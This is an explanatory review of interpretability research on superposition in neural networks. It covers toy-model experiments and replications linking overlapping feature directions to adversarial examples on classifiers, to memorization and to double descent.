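# Superposition as an explanation of adversarial examples, memorization and double descent: from toy models to larger networks

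## Features, superposition and interference

Superposition occurs when a neural network layer stores more properties of the input than it has dimensions, so that the stored properties overlap. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, proposed it to explain why single neurons often respond to unrelated things. Since 2022 some of them have also applied it to adversarial examples, memorization and double descent. Adversarial examples are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice that still make a good image classifier change its answer. Memorization is puzzling because networks can memorize individual training examples and still do well on new ones. In double descent, more data or a larger model makes a network worse before it makes it better. The clearest evidence for a common cause comes from very small networks trained on invented data, and the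 researchers who built them doubted from the start how far the results apply to larger networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) leaves open whether its account of memorization "generalizes at all to real models".

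### Features as directions

A layer of a network outputs a list of m numbers, its activations. Each position in the list is a neuron, and the whole list is a point in an m-dimensional activation space. A feature is a property of the network's input that the network represents in this space, such as a picture containing a floppy ear or a sentence being in French.

The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues loosely define features as properties of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they admit that this is slightly circular. They also considered counting any function of the input, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Another option they considered was to count only properties that people understand, but that would exclude any unnamed chemical structure that a protein-folding network may well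 represent.

Most work on superposition also assumes that features are directions. Under this assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, each feature i has a fixed vector wᵢ in activation space, and a layer that holds n features at strengths x₁ to xₙ has the activations

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

The strengths may depend on the pixels or words in a very complicated way, because only the step from strengths to activations has to be linear.

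An m-dimensional space has room for at most m directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. The inner product is the usual measure of how close two directions are to a right angle. For two vectors of length 1, it is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) recalls the classical result that, for any fixed tolerance, the number of unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are all within that tolerance of zero can grow exponentially with m. A layer with a few thousand dimensions could therefore, in principle, hold millions of features.

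Superposition is the use of this extra room. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition with two conditions. There must be more features than dimensions, with at least some of the feature directions overlapping, and some decoder must be able to recover every feature's strength approximately from h. Sometimes the architecture alone forces the overlap. For example, the image classifier ResNet-18 computes scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 dimensions. A layer with fewer dimensions than features or classes to represent is called a bottleneck.

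The idea of superposition is older than its name. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, traces it to early work on embeddings, the vectors that represent words or other inputs. The paper also connects it to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a mostly-zero signal from few measurements.

A layer with more features than neurons is bound to have some polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. But polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the example of two features that each lie along a separate neuron. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, yet the feature directions stay at right angles and no information is lost. A count of polysemantic neurons is therefore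 at best a hint of superposition, and one has to check the inner products between feature directions, which rotation doesn't change.

### Interference and sparsity

The simplest way to read feature j out of the activations is to project h onto its direction. If the directions all have length 1, the result is

wⱼ·h = xⱼ + Σ xᵢ(wⱼ·wᵢ), summing over every i other than j

The first term is feature j's own activation, the value we want to read out. The sum is interference, the spurious effect of the other features, each weighted by its inner product with wⱼ. Another feature contributes only if it is active and overlaps with j.

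Sparsity makes the first of these rare. The sparsity S is the probability that a feature is zero in an input. It is plausibly high for many features, since most image patches contain no dog's head and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. In a layer with 1,000 features and S = 0.999, about one feature is active at a time. If feature strengths run from 0 to 1 and no inner product between two different features' directions exceeds 0.1 in absolute value, the typical reading is off by at most 0.1.

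None of this holds for inputs chosen by an adversary. Stevinson and colleagues point out that an adversary can activate features in combinations that natural data never produces. Suppose that feature j has an inner product of 0.1 with each of 100 other features. Raising each of the others by 0.05 hardly changes any of them, but their contributions to the reading of j all have the same sign and add up to 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. This is half of what j would show at full strength, though xⱼ has not changed. The argument that superposition causes adversarial examples relies on sums like this. Elhage and colleagues first tested it in 2022, in the small network described next.

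### The toy autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrower layer. In the version that Elhage and colleagues used, the input x is simply a list of n feature strengths, each of them zero with probability S and otherwise drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to m numbers and tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

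x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, and its columns are the feature directions w₁ to wₙ. Its transpose Wᵀ uses the same directions to read the features back. The bias b adds one adjustable number to each reading, and the ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summing over features and inputs

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, a weight that the experimenter sets. The entries of WᵀW are the inner products wᵢ·wⱼ, so this one matrix lists all the interference in the model. The experimenters know what the features are because they made them up, and in a real network nobody is in that position.

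When interference gives an inactive feature a negative reading, the ReLU changes it to zero, which is the correct value, so the interference adds no loss. Without the ReLU, the loss from interference always outweighs the gain from an extra feature, and the model does best to keep only the m most important features.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in a single dimension with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, where each feature is either 0 or 1. If only the first is active, the raw readings are 1 and −1, and the ReLU turns them into the correct values, 1 and 0. The scheme fails only when both are active, because they cancel and h is zero. Each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S, so both are active with probability p² and the expected squared error is 2p². Giving the dimension to one feature and always reading the other as zero has an expected squared error of p.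 Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. At S = 0.9, the error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without. A purely linear decoder never recovers more than half of the variance of either feature from this code, however sparse the inputs are.

### Five features in two dimensions

The standard picture of superposition is a pentagon, with five features represented by unit vectors spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane. Each vector has an inner product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. With the features numbered in order around the circle and a bias of zero, the readings for a few inputs are as follows.

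| Features active at strength 1 | Raw readings of features 1 to 5 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1.31, 1.31, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the ReLU removes the two large errors and leaves two small ones. When two neighbouring features are active together, each has a reading of 1.31 instead of 1. Levine uses this case to illustrate interference. The error is worse in the last row, where features 1 and 3 add up to a vector that points exactly along the direction of feature 2, so feature 2 has the strongest reading even though it is absent.

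A negative bias can remove the small positive errors. When a single feature is active, a bias of −0.31 is enough, but it also cuts the true reading from 1 to 0.69. Longer vectors can restore it. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, a lone feature at full strength reads 1 and all the others read 0, but a lone feature at strength 0.5 reads only 0.28. The bias suppresses errors on inactive features but also distorts weak signals, and the best balance depends on the data. Since the ReLU removes negative overlap in the single-feature case without reducing the true reading, positive overlap is more damaging, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reserves the term "harmful interference" for it.

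Two measures of superposition recur in the literature. Features per dimension is ‖W‖²_F/m, where the squared Frobenius norm ‖W‖²_F is the sum of the squares of all the entries of W. A feature that the model represents fully adds about 1 to that sum and a feature that it ignores adds about 0, so the norm roughly counts the features stored. For the pentagon the measure is 5/2. The other measure, dimensionality, is the share of a hidden dimension that one feature has to itself:

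Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σ(ŵᵢ·wⱼ)², summing over every j, including i

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature with its own dimension has D = 1, each feature in an opposite pair has 1/2, and a feature the model has not learned has 0. In the pentagon the sum is 1 + 2(0.31)² + 2(0.81)² = 2.5, which gives each feature 2/5, and the five shares add up to the two dimensions available. Shi and colleagues set out a lower bound of n(n − m)/m on the sum of squared inner products over all ordered pairs of n unit vectors in m dimensions. The bound is 7.5 here, and the pentagon meets it exactly, so rearranging the vectors would not reduce the total overlap. Training can still affect how the overlap is distributed among the pairs and which sign it has.

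### Finding directions in a trained network

The matrix W of feature directions is not given for a real network, so researchers have to estimate the directions from recorded activations. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network trained to reconstruct each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. A penalty on the total strength of the directions in use keeps the combinations sparse. Levine asks whether the learned directions are the features that the network uses or only a convenient coordinate system. Classical theory guarantees a unique answer, up to relabelling and rescaling, when the true combinations are exactly sparse and varied enough, but the features of real networks occur together too often to meet those conditions. This doubt applies to any claim about superposition in a large model that relies on an SAE.

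### Attacks, memorization and double descent

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong, even though the correct answer has not changed. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In one demonstration, they altered a set of photographs almost imperceptibly, and an image classifier labelled them all as ostriches. They also described transfer, in which an attack made for one model also works on another, even one trained on different examples.

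The standard way to find such inputs is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes how the model's loss changes with each part of the input, takes a small step that raises the loss, pulls the result back if it has strayed further than a fixed distance ε from the original, and repeats. Under the common rule that no pixel may change by more than ε, one step is

x ← Π(x + α·sign(∇ₓL))

where α is the step size, ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and Π does the pulling back. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that PGD is about as strong as an attack that relies on gradients alone can be, and built a defence around it. In adversarial training, the model learns from attacked inputs. Formally, training looks for the parameters θ that minimize the average of the largest loss an allowed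 change δ can cause:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

with y the correct label and E the average over the data. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under an attack of a given size, measures how well this has worked.

Memorization has more than one meaning. In work on classifiers, it usually means a network's ability to fit randomly assigned labels, which no general rule could predict. In work on language models, it more often means reproducing passages of the training text, and *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) separates word-for-word copies from near copies. Neither meaning is simply the opposite of learning. A model that gives the value of 2¹⁰⁰ may have seen it in training or worked it out, so *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) argues that a definition must separate what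 a model has stored about one sample from what it could produce by generalizing.

Henighan and colleagues connect memorization to superposition through sparsity. No two passages of text occur at the same moment, so they hardly interfere and are well suited to sharing dimensions. Giving each passage its own neuron would be very wasteful. A datapoint feature is a direction that represents one training example and serves to memorize it, while a generalizing feature represents a property shared by many inputs. The dimensionality formula applies to training examples too, with the hidden vector h of each example in place of wᵢ. If T examples form a regular polygon in two dimensions, each has a dimensionality of 2/T. Henighan and colleagues looked for such arrangements by training the toy autoencoder on finite datasets.

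Double descent is a pattern in which test error, the error on inputs that the model did not see in training, falls, rises and then falls again. It can appear as the model grows, as training continues, or as the dataset grows, in which case there is a range where adding data increases test error. According to *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019), test error peaks when a model is only just able to fit its training set. Belkin and colleagues made the pattern widely known in 2018, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back about three decades earlier and notes that linear models also show it. According to the superposition account, test error rises at the point where a model changes from datapoint features to generalizing ones.

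## The first toy experiment on adversarial vulnerability

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues tested whether superposition makes the toy autoencoder easier to attack. Without superposition, the first row of WᵀW is (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the zeros become small positive and negative numbers, which an attacker can exploit by slightly changing the other features. More training data may not help, because on sparse data even the best possible model uses superposition.

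### Constructing the attack

Elhage and colleagues trained models at a range of sparsities and attacked each one. The attacker could add any change δ to the input as long as the L2 norm of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, was at most ε. They set ε to a tenth of the average input norm.

They first searched for attacks by following gradients, but this worked badly on very sparse data. When an output's value before the ReLU is negative, the ReLU sets it to zero, and a tiny change to the input leaves it there. The gradient through that output is then zero, so the search finds nothing to exploit, even if a slightly larger change would make the value positive. Security researchers call this gradient masking. On the sparsest data the ReLUs output zero 99% of the time, so a failed attack was weak evidence that a model was robust.

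They therefore calculated the attacks from W. Before the ReLU, output i is a linear function of the input, with row i of WᵀW as its coefficients. The change of a given length that raises a linear function most is the one that points along its coefficients. Writing rᵢ for that row, the attack is

δ = ε rᵢ/‖rᵢ‖

and it raises the raw reading of output i by ε‖rᵢ‖. Elhage and colleagues worked out this attack for every output and kept the one that harmed the model's performance most. They then expressed vulnerability relative to a model without superposition, so that a value of 3 means three times as vulnerable as that model.

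Adversarial vulnerability rose sharply as superposition formed, to more than three times the baseline. It closely followed the number of features per dimension across the range of sparsities.

### The pentagon by hand

Elhage and colleagues reported this match without deriving it. The pentagon, with its five features in two dimensions, illustrates why one might expect it.

Suppose first that there is no ReLU and no bias. If feature 1 has a dimension to itself, r₁ is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The best attack raises feature 1 by ε, and output 1 rises by ε. In the pentagon, r₁ is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). The squares of these entries add up to 2.5, so the row has length √2.5 ≈ 1.58, and the best attack on output 1 is

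δ = ε(0.63, 0.20, −0.51, −0.51, 0.20)

Output 1 now rises by 1.58ε. The change to feature 1 contributes 0.63ε of this, and interference from the other four features contributes 0.95ε. Relative to output 1's value before the attack, the squared error is 2.5ε², compared with ε² without superposition. The ratio of 2.5 equals the pentagon's number of features per dimension.

The match is exact when all the feature vectors have length 1 and spread evenly through the space, so that WWᵀ is n/m times the identity matrix. Shi and colleagues use the pentagon as their example. The squared length of row i is wᵢᵀWWᵀwᵢ, which then equals n/m for every feature. For vectors of length 1, the squared length is also the reciprocal of the feature's dimensionality, so features with a smaller share of a dimension are easier to attack.

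If the vectors have length 1 but are spread unevenly, the average squared row length is greater than the number of features per dimension. For example, with three features in two dimensions, one feature can have its own axis while the other two point in opposite directions along the second axis. The squared row lengths are then 1, 2 and 2, which average 1.67, compared with 1.5 features per dimension. An attacker who can choose which output to attack gets the largest of these squared lengths, 2.

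The attack on output 1 also changes the other outputs, and the ReLU has a large effect on these changes. The table compares three arrangements. The last column assumes a bias of zero, a small ε and an input in which only the attacked feature is active.

| Arrangement | Features per dimension | Squared change in the attacked output | Total over all outputs, no ReLU | Total over all outputs, with ReLU |
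|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right angles | 1 | ε² | ε² | ε² |
| Opposite pairs | 2 | 2ε² | 4ε² | 2ε² |
| Pentagon | 2.5 | 2.5ε² | 6.25ε² | 3.0ε² |

Without the ReLU, the total grows as the square of features per dimension. The ReLU keeps outputs at zero when the attack pushes them further below zero, which brings the total back close to features per dimension.

The ReLU can also block an attack completely. If only feature 3 is active, at strength 1, the raw reading of feature 1 is −0.81. An attack with ε = 0.1 raises that reading by only 0.16, so output 1 stays at zero and the attacker has to target another output.

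A negative bias adds another threshold that an attack must cross, but the longer vectors that compensate for it also make attacks stronger. With the squared length of 1.45 from the earlier example, features per dimension grows by a factor of 1.45 and the squared row length by a factor of 1.45² ≈ 2.1, so the two measures no longer agree exactly.

The pentagon attack lowers features 3 and 4, which makes them negative if they were at zero, but features are never negative in the training data. An attacker who could only raise inactive features would move output 1 by 1.09ε, hardly more than without superposition. So when only feature 1 is active, most of the extra vulnerability comes from feature values that the data could not contain.

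### How far the authors took it

Elhage and colleagues were "hesitant to speculate" about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, and noted that there are compelling theories that do not involve superposition. Their evidence was a correlation in a toy model that differs from an image classifier in two important ways. The toy model's input is the list of features, so an attacker can set each feature directly. Someone attacking a photograph can only change pixels, and there may be no small change to the pixels that produces the combination of features the attack needs. The toy model also reconstructs its input instead of predicting a label, so a successful attack only increases the reconstruction error.

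Features per dimension also doesn't carry over easily to other networks. In the toy autoencoder, the same matrix W encodes the features and reads them back, so the length of its columns has a definite meaning. In a ReLU classifier without biases, doubling a weight matrix quadruples its squared norm but doesn't change which class gets the highest score.

Elhage and colleagues described what a "superposition maximalist" could try to explain. If superposition causes adversarial vulnerability, robust models should perform worse, because they have to give up some features, and they should be easier to interpret. Attacks should also transfer between models trained on similar data if correlations in the data largely determine which features overlap, because those models would have similar weaknesses. Researchers had already observed all of this in real networks, so the hypothesis fits known facts,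 which is weaker support than a successful new prediction.

They also briefly tested the reverse relationship, using adversarial training to try to reduce superposition. To save computation, they attacked one randomly chosen feature at a time with the calculated attack. Superposition fell, but eliminating it took attacks with 80% of the input's norm, eight times the relative size used to measure vulnerability. They thought stronger attacks might work better but did not try them, because adversarial training is complex and takes a lot of computation.

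### Sparsity changes the test as well as the model

The experiment has a confound. Elhage and colleagues controlled superposition by changing the sparsity S, but S also determines how many features are active in each model's test inputs. The rise in vulnerability could therefore come partly from the inputs, not only from the overlap between features. Elsewhere in the paper, they warn against comparing losses across sparsities, because the losses are on different tasks.

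Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, acknowledged this problem but argued that it should bias the result in the opposite direction. When fewer features are active, fewer ReLUs are above zero, so an attack can act through fewer outputs. Sparser inputs should therefore make a model look more robust, and the experiment would underestimate the effect of superposition.

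The size of the attack supports the same conclusion. Since ε is a tenth of the average input norm, it shrinks as the inputs become sparser. With 100 features, ε falls from about 0.58 at S = 0 to about 0.18 at S = 0.9, although an active feature is just as strong on average. These arguments are reasonable, but they do not measure how much the change of inputs matters. Measuring that requires models with different amounts of superposition and the same data. Gorton and Lewis point to their adversarially trained models, which they say show the same trend.

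### The reproduction and an unexplained dip

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated other parts of the 2022 paper before it came out, but none reported repeating the adversarial experiment. Gorton and Lewis, of the interpretability company Goodfire, repeated it three years later. They trained 30 models with 100 equally important features and 20 hidden dimensions, varying the share of active features from 100% down to 10%. With the original style of attack, vulnerability correlated with features per dimension at about 0.99.

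This confirms the original finding, but it doesn't show whether vulnerability grows in proportion to features per dimension or faster. Both quantities rise with sparsity, and any two quantities that rise together fairly smoothly are highly correlated, even when one isn't proportional to the other. For numbers spread evenly between 1 and 3, for example, x and x² have a correlation of 0.99.

For their main results, Gorton and Lewis used a different attack. The calculated attack finds the largest possible change in a single output, but the model's loss sums the squared errors of all the outputs, and another change to the input may raise that sum more. They therefore took one step along the gradient of the loss, after adding a little noise to the input to get around masked gradients. Their sweep also stopped well short of the extreme sparsity at which gradient attacks had failed for Elhage and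 colleagues.

Vulnerability again rose with superposition overall, but it dipped where the models arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. In this sweep, superposition began at a sparsity of about 0.4, and the models switched from opposite pairs to denser arrangements at about 0.75. Between these values, vulnerability fell, though one would expect it to level off because features per dimension did so for a while, as in the 2022 experiments.

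The hand calculation does not explain the dip, because the totals after the ReLU in the table rise steadily, from ε² for features at right angles to 2ε² for opposite pairs and 3.0ε² for the pentagon. The shrinking attack size probably does not explain it either. ε keeps shrinking as the inputs get sparser, even while the arrangement of features stays much the same, but it shrinks in the same way for the original style of attack, where a correlation of 0.99 makes a large dip unlikely.

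Gorton and Lewis list the dip among their unexpected findings and conjecture that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others with the same amount of superposition. A later toy study, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, is consistent with that conjecture. In its adversarially trained models, the features that survive training tend to form pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, though the study doesn't explain why.

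## Predicting attacks on classifiers from overlapping class directions

Stevinson and colleagues moved from the toy autoencoder to classifiers, where an attack either changes the answer or fails. They argue that the overlap between class directions determines which attacks work, and that attacks transfer because networks trained on similar data develop similar overlaps. They first reported their experiments in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) and revised many of the figures for the 2026 version.

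### The largest-sum task

The input is a list of numbers split into k groups of equal size, one for each class. The correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. The numbers are drawn at random with sparsity S, as in the toy autoencoder.

The main network has no ReLU and no biases. It compresses the input x to m dimensions and then computes one score for each class:

h = Wₑx

z = Wh

The encoder Wₑ has one column for each input number. Row i of the decoder W is wᵢ, the direction of class i, and the network chooses the class with the highest score zᵢ = wᵢ·h. Training minimizes the cross-entropy, a loss that is low when the correct class scores well above the others. In the trained networks, the encoder columns for the inputs of class i point along wᵢ, so the decoder is in effect the transpose of the encoder. When k is greater than m, the class directions cannot all be at right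 angles to each other.

Such a narrow network can only do the task well if the inputs are sparse. With ten classes in two dimensions, accuracy was 22% when every input was active and 95% when only 2% were active.

The task's main advantage is that experimenters can recompute the correct answer after any change to the input. With photographs, they have to assume that a small change does not alter the true class. Stevinson and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed while the same group still had the largest sum. They also ran a version with ReLUs, biases and a squared-error loss to check that the results did not depend on using a linear network.

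### The best attack

Suppose an attacker wants to move an input from class i to class j. The lead of class j over class i is (wⱼ − wᵢ)·h. A change δ to the input changes h by Wₑδ, so it changes the lead by

(wⱼ − wᵢ)·Wₑδ = δ·g, where g = Wₑᵀ(wⱼ − wᵢ)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a vector δ of fixed length has the largest inner product with g when it points the same way as g. The best attack of length ε is therefore

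δ = ε g/‖g‖

This is Proposition 1 of the paper. It has the same form as the attack Elhage and colleagues calculated for the autoencoder, except that it uses the difference between two rows of the overlap matrix instead of a single row.

According to the formula, the attacker should change each input in proportion to the inner product of that input's direction with wⱼ − wᵢ. If all the class directions are at right angles, the attack raises the inputs of class j, lowers those of class i and leaves the rest unchanged, but if they overlap, it also changes inputs that belong to other classes. In one attack on a network with seven classes in two dimensions, the signs and sizes of the changes followed these inner products, although the changes looked arbitrary when listed by class.

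Two classifiers can have different best attacks even if their weight matrices have equal rank, meaning that they use the same number of dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues show this with two three-class examples. To illustrate how it can happen, the table compares two arrangements in a plane, with a single input per class. It lists the best attack from class 2 to class 1, up to scaling.

| Arrangement of the three class directions | Change to input 1 | Change to input 2 | Change to input 3 |
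|---|---|---|---|
| 120 degrees apart | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Class 1 on its own axis, classes 2 and 3 opposite each other | +1 | −1 | +1 |

The input (0.50, 0.60, 0) belongs to class 2. Changing each number by 0.04 can give (0.54, 0.56, 0.04), where class 2 still has the largest input. If classes 2 and 3 have opposite directions, class 3's input is subtracted from class 2's score, leaving 0.56 − 0.04 = 0.52. Class 1 scores 0.54, so the network wrongly chooses class 1. If the three directions are 120 degrees apart, classes 1 and 2 score 0.24 and 0.27, and the network still correctly chooses class 2.

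The 120-degree arrangement has no adversarial examples, even though it has three classes in two dimensions. Every pair of directions has an inner product of −0.5, so each class's score is 1.5 times its own input minus half the total of all the inputs. Subtracting the same amount from every score cannot change their order, so overlap harms a linear classifier of this kind only if it is uneven. Accuracy figures in the 2025 version fit this. Networks with three classes in two dimensions made almost no errors at any sparsity, whereas networks with four classes got only 67% right when every input was active.

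### Why a close match is weak evidence

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether real attacks follow the formula by training five networks for each of three sizes and attacking each network 1,000 times with PGD. They measured the cosine between each successful attack and the best attack according to Proposition 1. The average was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random changes of the same length had an average cosine of about zero.

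They concluded that PGD exploits the interference between class directions. But Proposition 1 holds for every linear classifier, with or without superposition. *DeepFool* (2015) had already shown that the smallest successful attack on any multiclass linear classifier moves the input straight to the nearest boundary between two classes. For a network whose weight matrix is the product WWₑ, this attack moves the input along Wₑᵀ(wⱼ − wᵢ).

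PGD is also bound to find roughly this direction, because it follows the gradient of the loss. If qₗ is the probability that the network gives to class l, the gradient for an input of class i is

∇ₓL = Σ qₗWₑᵀ(wₗ − wᵢ), summing over all classes l

The gradient is a weighted average of the best attacks towards each of the other classes. When one of those classes has most of the remaining probability, the gradient points in almost the same direction as the best attack towards that class. A high cosine therefore confirms that PGD works as an optimizer on a linear network.

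A 2026 replication ran PGD past the first change of answer, where the original attack had stopped, and the average cosine rose to 1.00 at all three sizes. It also attacked networks with as many dimensions as classes, whose class directions can all be at right angles. PGD again matched the formula, but the attacks failed to change the networks' answers. Because PGD matches the formula both with and without superposition, the match is not evidence that superposition is responsible for adversarial examples.

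The random baseline was also too easy to beat. Any change that fools the network has to point partly towards the boundary, even if it was chosen at random. When the replicators kept only the random changes that succeeded, the average cosine with the best attack was 0.64 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.43 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.21 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

Stevinson and colleagues forced one class direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs. This result also follows from the formula, since the inner product of that direction with wⱼ − wᵢ is zero.

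### Success rates

The attack success rate is much better evidence. If the class directions have equal length and are at right angles, each score is proportional to the sum of one group, so an attacker can only change the network's answer by also changing the correct answer. If the directions overlap, an attack can change the network's answer without changing the correct one.

A simple case shows how quickly. Take k class directions spaced evenly around a circle, one input per class, and an input in which one class is active at strength 1. Its lead over a neighbouring class is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between neighbours. An attack of length ε reduces this lead by ε‖g‖, and for evenly spaced directions ‖g‖² is (k/m)·2(1 − cos θ). The smallest successful attack therefore has length

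ε = √((1 − cos θ)·m/2k)

if the attacker may also push inputs slightly below zero. For four, six and eight classes in two dimensions, this gives 0.50, 0.29 and 0.19. Changing the correct answer takes a change of 0.71 however many classes there are. For two classes at right angles, the smallest successful attack also has length 0.71, which leaves no room for adversarial examples.

The trained networks followed this pattern. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, in the original experiments and in the replication.

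| Classes per dimension (k/m) | m = 2, original | m = 2, replication | m = 5, original | m = 5, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

Robust accuracy falls in every column of the table as the classes become more crowded. The fact that more classes give the attacker more wrong answers to aim for cannot fully explain this drop, because networks with five classes in five dimensions were more robust than networks with four classes in two.

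Some magnitudes differed in the replication, and the replicators traced the differences to the training and the attack. They trained for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000, which made their networks with m = 2 more robust. At m = 5 they mostly found lower robustness, because their PGD attack started from several random points and took larger steps. The original paper described these settings, but its released code left them out. When the replicators ran that code unchanged at m = 5, robust accuracy rose slightly, from 95.0% to 97.0%, as k/m went from 1 to 2, instead of falling. The steady fall reappeared with the stronger attack.

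The replicators also found that attacks succeeded more often between classes whose directions interfered more strongly, so the arrangement predicted which pairs were vulnerable as well as how vulnerable the network was on average. Together with the results for k = m, this is good evidence that uneven overlap causes adversarial examples in this task. However, the network's architecture forces the overlap, and the main version has no nonlinear step to filter out the interference.

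### Transfer between toy networks

Proposition 2 concerns two networks whose class and input directions differ only by a rotation or reflection Q. Rotating all the vectors leaves their inner products unchanged:

(QWₑ)ᵀ(Qwⱼ − Qwᵢ) = WₑᵀQᵀQ(wⱼ − wᵢ) = Wₑᵀ(wⱼ − wᵢ)

The best attack is therefore the same for both networks. Stevinson and colleagues use this to explain why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar data would learn the same arrangement of directions in different orientations, and so would have the same weaknesses.

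The proposition is true, but it follows directly from its assumptions. If the inner products are the same and each decoder is the transpose of its encoder, the two networks give identical scores for every input, so an attack on one works on the other. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. If two networks compute the same function and an invertible matrix turns the internal activations of one into those of the other, any change to the input has the same effect on both, whether or not the matrix preserves angles. A change made directly to the activations usually does not carry over. For a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the average size of its effect on the second network is about 3.5% of that on the first, and it is as likely to help as to harm.

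So the explanation depends on the claim that separate training runs produce the same arrangement. Seven classes spaced evenly around a circle can be ordered in 360 ways, not counting rotations and reflections, and nothing in uncorrelated data favours one order over another. Stevinson and colleagues therefore varied the correlations between inputs. In the uncorrelated condition, each input was active independently of the others. In the paired condition, they linked the inputs of one class to those of another so that they were active together. In the global condition, they placed the classes in a fixed circular order and made neighbours likely to be active at the same time.

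Attacks made for one network fooled another, trained from a different random start, 5% of the time in the uncorrelated condition, 33% in the paired condition and 98% in the global condition. The 2025 version had reported 18%, 32% and 94%. The similarity between networks' arrangements, measured by correlating their tables of cosines, rose with the transfer rate, from 0.23 to 0.47 to 0.88. The replication found the same order for both measures, but different magnitudes because its authors had to choose some of the settings.

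An appendix to the 2025 version gives evidence that correlated data doesn't raise transfer simply by making every network easier to fool. With four classes in two dimensions and the weakest attack, robust accuracy was similar on uncorrelated data (94.9%) and fully correlated data (95.8%), but the share of attacks that transferred rose from 21% to 98%.

It is less clear why correlations determine the arrangement. According to the 2025 version, networks arrange classes that are often active together to minimize interference between them. The replicators found this only when the network had spare dimensions. In narrow networks, the directions of paired classes moved closer as their correlation increased, until each pair shared a single direction. With six classes in two dimensions, this left about three distinct directions. This finding does not undermine the explanation of transfer, which requires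 only that separate networks learn the same arrangement.

### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

An image classifier for ten classes usually has far more than ten dimensions in its last layer, so the class directions don't have to overlap. To create overlap, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a bottleneck just before the class scores in a vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. In the 2025 version, they repeated the experiment with ResNet-18, a convolutional network.

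They trained a six-layer ViT with 512 dimensions on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They then froze its weights and replaced the last step with a linear encoder to m dimensions and a linear decoder to ten scores, with m between 2 and 10. The final part of the classifier therefore resembles the toy network, but an attacker can only affect it by changing the pixels, which pass through all the earlier layers first.

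In the toy task, the inputs changed by an attack are directly visible. For images, the paper compares two lists, each with one entry per class. The input profile measures how strongly the attack's pixel changes push towards or away from each class. The latent profile is the pattern predicted from the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two profiles was 0.89 at m = 2 and fell to 0.16 at m = 10. The paper interprets the high correlation in narrow bottlenecks as a sign that attacks on image classifiers use interference in the way the toy model predicts.

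Part of the correlation follows from how the profiles are built. A small change in the pixels shifts a class's score by approximately the inner product of the pixel change and the score's gradient. Since the scores are Wh, the shifts in all ten scores are approximately WΔh, where Δh is the change in the bottleneck's activations. The input profile is therefore approximately WΔh, and the latent profile also comes from W.

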